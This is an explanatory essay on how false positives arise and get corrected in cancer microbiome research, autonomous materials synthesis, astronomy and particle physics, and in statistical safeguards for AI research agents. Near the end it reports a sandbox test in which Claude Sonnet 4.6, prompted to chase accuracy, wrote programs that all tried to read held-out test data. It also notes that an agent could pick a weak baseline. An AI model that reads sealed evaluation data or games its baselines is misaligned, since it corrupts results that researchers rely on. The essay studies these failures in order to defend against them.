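The original team replied four months later in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), which maintained that each cancer type has its own microbes.

They said that the normalization software had received no information about cancer type. They also analysed each sequencing centre's samples separately, so that differences between centres could not affect the result, and found that the raw counts predicted cancer type about as well as the normalized ones. This is their best evidence, but it doesn't show what the raw counts measured. Human reads mislabelled as bacterial could differ between cancers, and so could contamination from hospitals and laboratories.

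They also ran the models on scrambled data, and accuracy dropped, as it should. But scrambling breaks any link between cancer type and artifacts too, so this check can't distinguish artifacts from microbes.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues scanned the database's microbial genomes and found human DNA in only about 1% of them. Removing all 145 affected genera made little difference to accuracy. But that 1% is nearly 600 of the 60,000 genomes, and a single fragment of human DNA is enough to inflate a count. The scan probably also missed some contaminated genomes. An average bladder sample in the 2020 data had about 240 genera with ten or more reads, and nearly all of those counts were inflated, so 145 contaminated genera can't account for them all. Sepich-Poore and colleagues also developed a more sensitive scan, which found at least twice as many contaminated genomes in the two other databases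 where they compared the methods.

Finally, the team objected that their critics had used a human genome that did not exist in 2020. That is a fair answer to a charge of carelessness, but the counts are still wrong, because reads that match a better human genome are human. The team's own estimate of the microbial share of the Atlas's reads had already fallen from 2.5% in the 2020 study to 0.08% in a 2022 follow-up. When they applied their critics' method to the whole Atlas, they still found differences between cancer types larger than chance would produce. This is a much weaker claim than near-perfect accuracy, and the models could no longer tell lung tumours from normal lung tissue.

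*Nature* asked outside experts to review the dispute and retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, some findings were affected and the conclusions based on them "are no longer supported". By then the paper had 610 citations and had been central to founding the company Micronoma. According to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review, Rob Knight, who led the research, accepted that the retraction was warranted but said the major conclusions were true.

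### What the same tumours contained

More than a dozen other studies had used the 2020 data, and each needed its own check. One had used the normalized counts to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. The researchers repeated the work with updated methods, could not reproduce their results and withdrew the paper (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*). Another study linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer with the shrimp virus tag. Its journal issued an *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024) while the researchers re-analysed their data.

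Ge and colleagues extended the re-analysis to all 5,734 whole-genome samples in the Atlas, from 25 cancer types. Half of the 2020 study's counts that they compared with their own were at least 56 times too high, and 5% were more than 9,000 times too high.

Their method could still detect microbes that were present. Of 64 cervical tumours, 50 had more than 1,000 reads from some type of HPV, compared with one of 66 non-tumour samples from cervical cancer patients. They also found *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer, but no evidence of a community of microbes in any cancer type. Most of the abundant species normally live on the skin or in the mouth or gut, and appeared in both tumours and healthy tissue, so they were probably contaminants. Baker's yeast, a common contaminant in sequencing laboratories, appeared in 2,312 samples.

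A 2022 study of fungi in the same tumours had a similar problem. It reported 656,503 reads from the fungus *Trichosporon asahii* in one lung sample. Ge and colleagues found that 99.99% of the matches fell on the same 80 letters of the fungal genome. Most of those letters were synthetic DNA from the sequencing process, mistakenly left in the published genome.

The full re-analysis appeared in *Science Translational Medicine* in September 2025, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. It came from Salzberg's group, so it is not independent of the first critique. Hermida and colleagues' failed reproduction is more independent, and they had good reason to want their result to hold up.

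Researchers still disagree about whether tumours contain faint traces of other microbes. Pourbahrighesmat, Tojjari and colleagues (2026), in *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, treat such traces as contested, but they regard the bacterial differences in the stool of people with colorectal cancer as much better established because they appear in several groups of patients.

### Forty-one materials in 17 days

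In the cancer study, people ran the analysis and wrote the conclusions. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, automates more of the process. Its robots mix powders, bake them and take X-ray measurements, and software interprets the results and chooses the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so, and made 41 of them in 17 days. The paper describes all 41 as novel. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

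The claim depends on knowing what the powders were. Atoms in a crystal repeat in a regular arrangement, so the crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles. A plot of the scattered X-rays shows a series of peaks, whose positions and heights serve as a fingerprint. The A-Lab's software interpreted these plots as follows:

1. It simulated 200 slightly different patterns for the target and for each known compound made of the same elements. The target's patterns came from its calculated structure, since the software had no measured one.
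2. A neural network learned to recognize the simulated patterns and then received the measured one. The software ran 100 copies of the network, each with half its connections removed at random, and took the most common answer.
3. A second program checked the answer with a technique called Rietveld refinement. It adjusted a model of the crystals, and the proportions of each compound in the mixture, until the calculated pattern came as close as possible to the measured one.
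4. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab recorded a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe, if any were left.

The network could identify only the compounds it had been trained on. The refinement program's training data consisted of only eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, according to Szymanski and colleagues' supplement. Even a close fit doesn't prove what a powder is, because different compounds can have nearly identical patterns.

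### Known compounds under new names

Soon after publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems" (Chemistry World, 2024). He then worked with Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, to examine every compound. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the results.

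Much of their critique concerns the difference between ordered and disordered crystals. In an ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal has its own fixed positions, while in a disordered one the two metals share the same positions at random. Disorder is very common in real materials but hard to calculate, so the Materials Project, the database that supplied the targets, lists only ordered structures. The database can therefore contain an ordered version of a well-known disordered material that looks as if nobody has ever made it.

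Leeman and colleagues examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had counted as full successes, including two that needed human help. They listed four kinds of shortfall, and some compounds had more than one.

| Shortfall | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted very poorly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
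| Nothing showed the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database of known crystals | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, had the second and third shortfalls. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The team had fitted the pattern with a disordered structure. Mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide form this kind of disordered crystal, and chemists have studied them for years. The spacing of the atoms matched that of the mixture with the same composition.

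Five other compounds contained lead and antimony and are related to Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In three of the five compounds, the metals that would have to be ordered scatter X-rays almost equally, so X-rays could hardly have shown any ordering.

Only one of the 36 compounds, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of the four shortfalls. The A-Lab team now notes in its supplement that a mineral with this composition was described in 2023, after the team had submitted its paper. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

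They worked from images of the published plots, not the original measurements, and did not present their own fits as definitive. But a missing peak is visible in an image, and whether a compound is already known doesn't depend on the quality of the fit.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He posted more data to support the identifications and agreed that a person could fit the patterns better. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

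### The correction of 2026

Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* appeared in 2026. The team had refitted the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had checked the work. They removed one of the original 41 compounds because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. Of the other 40, they upheld 36 and declared four inconclusive, because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

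They also said that readers had misinterpreted the claim of novelty, and that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". That is hard to reconcile with the first version, which said most of the targets had no earlier synthesis reports. The corrected paper is titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, whereas the original title ended in "novel materials". It also states that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

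Under that definition, the two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both can accept that the A-Lab made a disordered magnesium nickel oxide of the intended composition. The team counts this as a correct identification, while the critics classify the material as already known.

Leeman and colleagues still think that several of the powders with poor fits were mixtures of known compounds, but the A-Lab team says that the patterns fit satisfactorily only if the target is present. Measuring the powders' chemical composition at a microscopic scale could help settle the disagreement.

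It is also unclear whether any of the compounds is new to science. The team itself found earlier reports of many of the targets or closely related compounds. It found none for CaNi(PO₃)₄ but thinks this compound probably belongs to a known family, and Leeman and colleagues list it among the compounds with a known disordered version.

### How the errors came to light

Correcting for multiple tests would not have changed either result. With 1,993 genera and 33 cancer types, there are about 66,000 possible comparisons, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of about 8 × 10^-7. The *Hepandensovirus* tag would easily pass, because an ordinary test gives it a p-value below 10^-100. The A-Lab's identifications involved no p-values. Its software compared each powder with a list of candidates, and the problems were in the contents of the list and the quality of the fit.

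Both sets of critics became suspicious because they knew the subject. A shrimp virus in a human adrenal gland looks absurd to a biologist, but a machine-learning model processes it as just one of nearly 2,000 columns of data. Palgrave and Schoop knew which oxides chemists had already made and what a good fit looks like. Readers could not have detected either problem from the headline figures of 95% to 100% accuracy and 41 successes out of 58.

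| | Cancer microbes | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | March 2020 | November 2023 |
| Published critique | October 2023 | March 2024 |
| Outcome | Retraction, June 2024 | Correction, 2026 |

The critique of the cancer study appeared three and a half years after publication, although Salzberg said his team found huge mistakes "almost right away" once they had downloaded the data. The retraction followed eight months later. The A-Lab critique appeared within about three months of publication, but the correction took nearly two more years.

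The A-Lab kept running in the meantime. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, it now goes through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People had to refit the patterns by hand to correct the results of the lab's first 17 days.

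## Follow-up observations of anomalies found by automated search

Re-analysing old data can show that the evidence never supported a claim, but checking whether an odd signal or object is real often means looking for it again in new data. Astronomers and particle physicists do this routinely because their searches produce far more candidates than discoveries.

Many of these searches use anomaly detection, an exploratory method that scores every item by how unusual it looks and ranks the items by score. A hypothesis test can find nothing, but an anomaly detector always ranks some item first, even in a dataset that holds nothing of interest. The score also has no built-in false-positive rate like the 5% of an ordinary test. In messy data, the strangest items are often faults, such as scratches or badly cropped images, because these look unlike the rest of the data. Researchers have to follow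 up the candidates to learn what share of them is real.

### Unusual galaxies in the Hubble archive

In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) of the European Space Agency describe a search with a useful yield among small images cut from the Hubble Space Telescope archive. They first trained their neural network, AnomalyMatch, on three images of edge-on dust discs around young stars and some ordinary images. The network then ranked unlabelled images, the researchers labelled high-ranked ones as interesting or ordinary, and the network trained on those labels. The training set grew to 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images. The ordinary images included crowded star fields and imaging faults, so the network learned to rank those low.

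The finished network scored all 99.6 million images in two and a half days, and the researchers inspected the 5,000 with the highest scores. These showed only 1,339 distinct objects, because the source catalogue had split many galaxies into several pieces. O'Ryan classified the objects by eye and checked them against the literature. They included 629 merging or interacting galaxies, 140 possible gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them) and 43 objects that fitted no known class. Another 163, or 12%, were ordinary.

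ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* reports more than 1,300 "true anomalies", but about 12% of these are ordinary images, and excluding them leaves 1,176. One expert judged which images were ordinary, without new observations. Earlier papers had already covered 54 of the 140 gravitational lenses, which provides a partial check. O'Ryan and Gómez describe the other 86 as candidates because a spiral arm can look like the arc of light in a lens, and only modelling or further observation can confirm them.

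The network made human inspection practical by cutting the number of images by a factor of 20,000. It found no new edge-on discs, its original target. Nobody knows how many unusual objects it ranked too low for anyone to inspect. But nearly all the objects on the list can still be observed, so other astronomers can check them.

### Eight radio signals that did not return

A radio signal may last only minutes. *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 480 hours of recordings from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia for signals from alien technology. Human transmitters cause most of the false alarms. To filter them out, the telescope points at a star for about five minutes and then elsewhere, three times over. A signal from the star should appear only in the three observations of it.

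Nobody has a real alien signal to train on, so the researchers trained the network on real recordings with simulated signals added. In tests on simulated data, its false-positive rate was below 1% at a confidence threshold of 90%. Even a 1% rate would produce more than a million false alarms across all the windows they searched.

| Stage of the search | Number left |
|---|---|
| Overlapping windows of data | about 115 million |
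| Flagged by the network | 2,917,789 |
| Above 90% confidence, outside the bands with most interference | 20,515 |
| Chosen by visual inspection | 8 |
| Found again in May 2022 | 0 |

The telescope recorded the eight signals in 2016 while observing five stars. When the researchers pointed it at the same stars for a day in 2022, the network flagged 72 events, none of which looked like the original eight.

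Ma and colleagues conclude only that the signals do not persist. Interference is a far more likely explanation than a transmitter that had stopped or turned away, given how much interference the search had to discard. Suppose that an interfering signal has an even chance of being on in each of the six observations. It will match the expected pattern one time in 64, so a search through millions of such signals is bound to find some that match.

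### How BLC1 turned out to be interference

In 2019 the same research programme, Breakthrough Listen, had found a more convincing signal. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains why it attracted attention. The Parkes telescope in Australia picked it up near 982 MHz while observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. No known natural source produces a signal with such a narrow range of frequencies. It lasted about five hours, too long for a passing aircraft or low satellite, and its frequency drifted smoothly, as it might if the transmitter were on a moving planet. The search software detected it only when the telescope pointed at the star.

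The team looked again on three days in November 2020 and for 12 hours a day over five days in 2021, and found nothing. As with the eight later signals, this did not show what the original had been. The answer came from other frequencies in the original recording:

1. The researchers searched for signals that appeared at the same time as BLC1 and drifted in proportion to their frequency, as signals with a common cause might. They found 111.
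2. Of these, 36 had the same shape over time as BLC1. A second search found 27 mirror images, which drifted the opposite way.
3. All 63 lookalikes also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star, so they were interference.
4. The gaps between BLC1 and three of the lookalikes were multiples of 2.000004 MHz, which fits a type of clock used in digital electronics.

BLC1 was therefore a by-product of human signals mixing inside an electronic device that nobody identified. Its strength happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's schedule. That would be a remarkable coincidence if there had been only one signal, but the software searched potentially hundreds of these by-products and flagged the one that matched.

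Sheikh and colleagues turned their investigation into a ten-step checklist that ends with re-observation. They say earlier programmes had relied heavily on re-observation alone. They also recommend observing from two sites at once, since local interference would rarely reach both.

### The look-elsewhere effect

An excess at one place in the data is less surprising when the search covered many places, because chance is more likely to produce an excess somewhere. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and geneticists use a genome-wide threshold for the same reason.

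In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, reported more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. A new particle that decays into two photons would produce such an excess. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) gives the chance of an excess this large without a new particle, where σ is the number of standard deviations above the expected background.

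| Experiment | Local significance | Chance at that mass | Chance at any mass searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9σ | 0.00005 | 0.018 |
| CMS | 3.4σ | 0.0003 | 0.055 |

For ATLAS, an excess this large is about 360 times as likely to arise by chance once the other masses are taken into account, as if the experiment had run 360 separate tests. This reduces the local significance of 3.9σ to a global significance of about 2σ. Particle physicists usually want 5σ before they announce a discovery.

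Theorists quickly proposed explanations, and *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) cites 121 papers that did so before the end of the month. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) argued that because one experiment had already identified the mass to check, the other experiment's excess at that mass needed no correction for searching many masses. It called the two excesses together "strong evidence for new physics".

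That is a reasonable way to combine two experiments, but it accounts only for the other masses in this one search. Physicists at the collider look for many kinds of particle, and a similar bump in any of those searches would have caused the same excitement. *What Makes A Discovery* starts from a chance of about 5 in a million and shows that an extra factor of 10,000 would raise it to 5%. The factor is only an example, since nobody has a list of every anomaly that physicists would have noticed.

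Kavanagh (2016), in *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS*, checked whether ATLAS had underestimated the ordinary background. The local significance held up under several other background models, so a better analysis of the same data would not have removed the excess.

In August 2016 both experiments reported results from about four times as much new data, and the excess was gone. If it had been a real signal, its significance should have risen from 3.9σ to about 7.8σ, because significance grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data.

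An excess with a weak global significance can still be real. *On the significance of the excesses* (2012) calculated a global significance of 2.2σ for an early ATLAS hint of the Higgs boson, about the same as for the 750 GeV excess. With more data, *Independent evaluation of the significance of the recent ATLAS and CMS data* (2012) put the local significance of the Higgs signal at 4.6σ and the global significance at 3.9σ. The correction from local to global significance also mattered less by then, because earlier data had narrowed the range of possible masses. The first results were inconclusive for both excesses. Data from new collisions settled both questions and showed that the Higgs boson was real.

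### Flashes on photographs from the 1950s

Anomalies in old photographs of the sky cannot be checked by photographing the same moment again. Between 1949 and 1958, the Palomar Observatory in California photographed the sky on glass plates, mostly before the first satellite, Sputnik, was launched in 1957. A project led by the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel used software to search scans of the plates for star-like spots with no counterpart in modern star catalogues. Its main list contains 107,875 such spots. Villarroel's team thinks some are sunlight glinting off artificial objects that were in orbit before humans had launched any.

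The team reported three patterns in 2025. Some spots lie along straight lines, and *Aligned, Multiple-transient Events in the First Palomar Sky Survey* puts the significance of one alignment at about 3.9σ. Fewer spots than expected lie in the Earth's shadow, where an object could not reflect sunlight. In a separate paper, Bruehl and Villarroel found spots on 15.6% of days within a day of a nuclear test, compared with 10.8% of other days (p = 0.008).

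Other astronomers had already questioned whether the spots were flashes. Hambly and Blair (2024), in *On the nature of apparent transient sources*, examined nine that appear together on a plate from April 1950. The nine spots were sharper than the images of stars, and hundreds of similar spots appeared on that plate and the neighbouring one. Hambly and Blair suggested that holes in the emulsion of intermediate plates used to copy the survey had produced at least some of them.

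Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, found a simpler problem with the nuclear link. Bruehl and Villarroel had counted all 2,718 days in the period, but the telescope took relevant plates on only 312 of them, and the main list has spots on 310 days. Nearly every day on which the telescope photographed the northern sky was therefore a day with a spot. Those days were 35% more likely to fall near a nuclear test than away from one, perhaps because astronomers and weapons testers both wanted clear, calm weather.

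Watters and colleagues then limited the comparison to days with observations, using an older and more strictly filtered list of 5,399 spots. Spots appeared on 51 of the 52 days near a test and on 238 of the other 260 (p = 0.1).

*A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on 370 observing nights. Spots appeared on 84.2% of nights near a nuclear test and 72.8% of other nights, with a p-value of 0.046. That value is one-tailed, so it counts only differences in the predicted direction, and counting both directions would roughly double it. The 370 nights also seem to include the nights when the telescope photographed only the southern sky, which the list of spots leaves out. Watters and colleagues count 56 such nights, none of which could have produced a spot on the list.

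A better argument from Villarroel and colleagues is that the number of spots per night was also higher near nuclear tests. Watters and colleagues did not examine this number. However, the p-value (below 0.001) comes from a Poisson model that treats spots as independent, when many occur in clusters.

### A deficit in the Earth's shadow

Villarroel and colleagues accept that up to two thirds of their spots may be false. They argue that this doesn't matter, because plate flaws should be no rarer inside the Earth's shadow than outside it. They put the significance of the deficit of spots in the shadow at 7.6σ. The January version of the critique had found no deficit in the list of 5,399 spots, but the reply pointed out that a list that small would be expected to show the effect at only about 1.6σ.

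That objection was fair, and in a June revision Watters and colleagues used a related list with about 149,000 usable spots. Only 11 of the 645 plates they considered touch the shadow, so one or two unusual plates can determine the result. One plate has nearly 20 times the average number of spots, while whole strips of sky have almost none.

To test the usual formula, which assumes that spots fall evenly and independently, the critics placed the outlines of the shadow on 11 randomly chosen plates and counted the spots inside, repeating this 100,000 times. The formula gave a deficit of 8σ or more in about 30% of the trials. The real shadow had a deficit of about 2σ in this list, close to the middle of the random results. The critics could not run the test on the main list because they did not have it, but a map of that list shows an empty strip crossing two of the most heavily shadowed plates.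 This strip would produce a deficit without any objects in orbit.

### The latest evidence on the plates

*Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (Doherty, 2026) reproduced the nuclear link using the original data and new code. *Geomagnetic storm suppression of photographic plate transient detections in the POSS-I archive* (Cann, 2026) added the strength of magnetic storms to the analysis and reported a stronger link. According to Cann, Doherty found 1.8 times the rate of spots near nuclear tests with a model that allows for clusters and adjusts for rain, cloud and moonlight. That answers part of the statistical criticism. But both analyses use the same plates, so they cannot show that the pattern would appear in new observations, and each added variable gives analysts another choice in how to run the analysis.

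*Mysterious Transients in the Palomar Observatory Sky Survey (POSS-1)* (2026) explains the spots with a form of dark matter and calls the nuclear correlation "a very natural outcome" of it. The paper offers this explanation before anyone has shown that the pattern is real, as did the 121 papers on the 750 GeV excess.

The best new evidence that some spots are real comes from different plates. *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* (Busko, 2026) examines photographs from a German telescope whose optics stretch the images of stars into a comet-like shape. The unexplained spots have the same distortion, which would be expected if they were made by light passing through the telescope, but not if they were flaws in the emulsion.

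Busko says the result does not establish what produced the light. The result also gives little support to the link to nuclear tests. According to the June preprint, several flashes occurred within days or weeks of a test, which is a wide window, and two date from 1950, when no country tested a nuclear weapon.

### When nobody can look again

A follow-up observation is decisive when a real effect would have to appear again and the new data are good enough to detect it. The 750 GeV excess met both conditions, since a real particle would keep appearing in collisions and the later data were sensitive enough to show it. A radio transmitter can stop transmitting, so failing to detect a radio signal again rules out only a lasting one.

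An independent check of the Palomar flashes would have required a second telescope to photograph the same field at the same moment. Yang and Villarroel (2026), in *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates*, searched for such a photograph of two groups of spots and found none of comparable depth. They also had the original 1950 plate inspected under a magnifier. All nine spots were on it, so holes in the copies cannot explain them. But the examiner thought the spots were probably flaws in the original emulsion, because they had sharper edges than stars. Yang and Villarroel reply that a flash lasting a second or less would also look sharp, but accept that magnification cannot settle the question.

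Astronomers have faced this problem before. Watters and colleagues recount how, from the 1970s, researchers searched archives of about 910,000 photographic plates for visible flashes from gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, violent explosions in space. After twenty years, they had found ten possible flashes that nobody could confirm or rule out. A satellite launched in 1996 made progress possible by locating new bursts quickly enough for telescopes to photograph them as they happened. Each burst occurred only once, but astronomers could keep observing new ones.

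Yang and Villarroel propose something similar, in which two or more stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart photograph the same field at the same time. Each station would record a flash in space from a slightly different angle, and the difference would give its distance. This could test whether such flashes occur now. It could not show the sky as it was before Sputnik, and Villarroel and colleagues say that similar objects would now be hard to tell apart from satellites and space debris.

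## Safeguards that limit false positives by design: error budgets and sealed data

An AI research system can test hundreds of hypotheses overnight, far more than anyone could check against new observations. Several researchers have therefore tried to build a limit on false positives into the search itself.

### Verdicts that cannot wait

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works on a finished list of p-values. An agent that chooses each hypothesis after seeing earlier results has no finished list, and the procedure's results would keep changing as the list grew. A p-value of 0.01 passes at the 5% level when it is the smallest of five, because its limit is 0.05/5 = 0.01. If the agent runs 95 more tests and finds nothing else of interest, the limit falls to 0.0005 and the agent has to withdraw the discovery. Human scientists also often choose hypotheses based on earlier results, as *Improving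 online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) points out.

Online methods make a final decision on each test as it arrives. The simplest method halves the significance threshold each time, from 0.025 to 0.0125 and so on, so the thresholds never add up to more than 0.05. But by the tenth test the threshold is about 0.00005, and the agent has little chance of finding anything.

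Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, proposed a more generous rule called LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". It treats the tolerance for error as a budget that each discovery tops up. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, applies a version of it to AI research systems. With a target FDR of 5%, it works as follows:

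1. The search starts with a budget, W₀, of 0.005.
2. Before each test, LORD sets a threshold based on how many tests the agent has run and when it made its earlier discoveries.
3. The test uses up an amount of budget equal to its threshold, whatever the result.
4. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, the result counts as a discovery and adds 0.045 to the budget.

The threshold for test number t is

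α_t = γ_t × W₀ + 0.045 × (γ_(t−τ) added up over all earlier discoveries)

Here τ is the number of the test that produced a discovery. The weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on are a fixed, decreasing series that adds up to 1, starting with 0.0535, 0.0116 and 0.0099. A discovery therefore raises the next threshold the most and each later one by less.

Sargsyan illustrates the rule with an AI system that tries five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. The p-values are invented, and the last column is calculated using the rule.

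| Test | Proposed improvement | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different type of model | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes | 0.0497 |
| 2 | Rescaling the variables | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no | 0.0473 |
| 3 | Tuning one setting | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes | 0.0917 |
| 4 | Another type of model | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no | 0.0888 |
| 5 | Fewer variables | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no | 0.0879 |

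The second threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.0535 × 0.045 = 0.00247. The p-value of 0.048 would pass an ordinary test at 0.05 but is nearly twenty times the second threshold. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to all five results at the end would have produced the same two discoveries.

The budget limits false discoveries because testing a nonexistent effect at a threshold of 0.002 produces 0.002 false positives on average. The expected number of false discoveries therefore cannot exceed the total spent. That total is at most 0.005 plus 0.045 for each discovery, so once there has been at least one discovery, it is no more than 5% of the number of discoveries.

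### The price of an error budget

Sargsyan simulated searches through 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, 41% of the discoveries were false, compared with 1.1% with LORD. But LORD detected only 29% of the real effects (about 58 of 200), while the fixed threshold detected 64% (about 128).

Most of that loss comes from correcting for many tests. Under the simulation's assumptions, Benjamini–Hochberg would find about 79 of the real effects if it were applied once all 2,000 p-values were available, and Bonferroni would find about 41. Deciding immediately therefore misses about 21 real effects, in addition to the 49 that Benjamini–Hochberg would miss.

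Online rules lose more statistical power when early tests find nothing. If an agent makes no discoveries in its first 99 tests, its threshold for the hundredth is about 0.000002, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests would allow 0.0005. The order of testing therefore matters. Javanmard and Montanari found that online rules can outperform Benjamini–Hochberg when real effects are rare and the most promising hypotheses are tested first.

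The proof that LORD controls the false discovery rate assumes that p-values for effects that don't exist are independent of all the others. An agent that tests every hypothesis on the same data breaks this assumption. Another version of LORD works under any dependence between tests, but its thresholds shrink faster.

### Keeping the held-out data out of reach

An agent can also ignore a budget, or spend it on invalid p-values. Sargsyan addresses the first problem with a control program that offers only one function for testing a hypothesis. That function calculates the threshold, compares the p-value with it and updates the budget, so the agent cannot compare a result with 0.05 instead.

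For the guarantee to hold, four conditions must be met:

- A test of an effect that does not exist gives a p-value below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and likewise for every other threshold.
- Each threshold depends only on earlier results.
- The p-value for an effect that does not exist is independent of earlier decisions.
- The search never spends more than its budget.

The control program enforces the second condition, and machine-checked proofs cover the fourth. To meet the third, each hypothesis gets its own slice of the held-out data, which no earlier test has used. This avoids the loss of reliability that Dwork and colleagues showed when held-out data is reused, but the slices are small. If 100 hypotheses split 10,000 held-out records equally, each test has only 100 records.

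Whether the first condition holds depends on the choice of test. An earlier version of the system used a common test that compares two models across overlapping splits of the same data. In trials with no real difference, that test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 37% of cases. Its replacement randomly swaps the two models' errors on each held-out record to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The false positive rate with this test was 4.9%.

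On real wine data, the old test reported three improvements, all with p-values below 0.0001. The p-values were wrong, but LORD accepted all three improvements because it does not check whether p-values are valid. With the new test and separate slices, the smallest p-value was 0.125 and the system reported no improvements. It missed at least one real effect, since rescaling the variables does help on this dataset. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-out records per hypothesis, the system found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones.

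Sargsyan also built a sandbox, a closed environment for running the agent's code, in which the held-out files do not exist. In a test of the sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs under two kinds of prompt, both of which gave the held-out file's location. One gave ordinary instructions, and none of the resulting programs tried to open the file. The other rewarded only accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find. All 99 working programs written under that prompt tried to read the file, and all of them succeeded outside the sandbox but failed inside it.

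The sandbox is not yet connected to the control program, so the wine experiment ran without it. The sandbox also cannot hide public data. The wine dataset comes with a widely used software library, so an agent could load it from there without opening the sealed file. Another gap, according to Sargsyan, is that an agent can choose a weak baseline so that any change looks like an improvement.

Two other failures are possible even if everything works as designed. Someone who restarts the system after a night without discoveries gets a new error budget, and the second run's records won't include the first run. Sealing the held-out data also doesn't protect against artifacts such as MaxMind's false spike in Kansas.

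### Evidence that can be multiplied

LORD produces one decision per test, but a broad hypothesis such as "this gene regulates that protein" may need several tests of different kinds. Combining their p-values can inflate the false positive rate if the agent decides after each test whether to run another, because it can stop as soon as the combined result looks significant.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. Testing with e-values is like starting with one dollar and betting the whole total on each test in turn, at odds that give no profit on average when there is no effect. The running total is the product of the e-values so far. If no effect exists, the chance that the total ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, regardless of when the agent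 decides to stop.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values in a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect:

1. One agent works out something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and designs a test of it. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the values.
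2. A language model checks whether the test is relevant to the main hypothesis and discards it if not.
3. A second agent writes and runs the code, and reports a p-value, p.
4. The system converts p into an e-value and multiplies the running total by it.
5. If the total reaches 10, POPPER accepts the hypothesis with a nominal error rate of 10%. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

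The published example tests the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. It converts a p-value, p, into an e-value, e, using the formula e = 0.5/√p.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do the gene and the pathway's genes rise and fall together across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
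| Do variants that change the gene's activity also change the pathway's? | test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The published total implies that the failed test counted as a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence. Being able to stop at any time also requires stronger evidence. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach a total of 10, whereas an ordinary test with a 10% error rate needs only 0.1.

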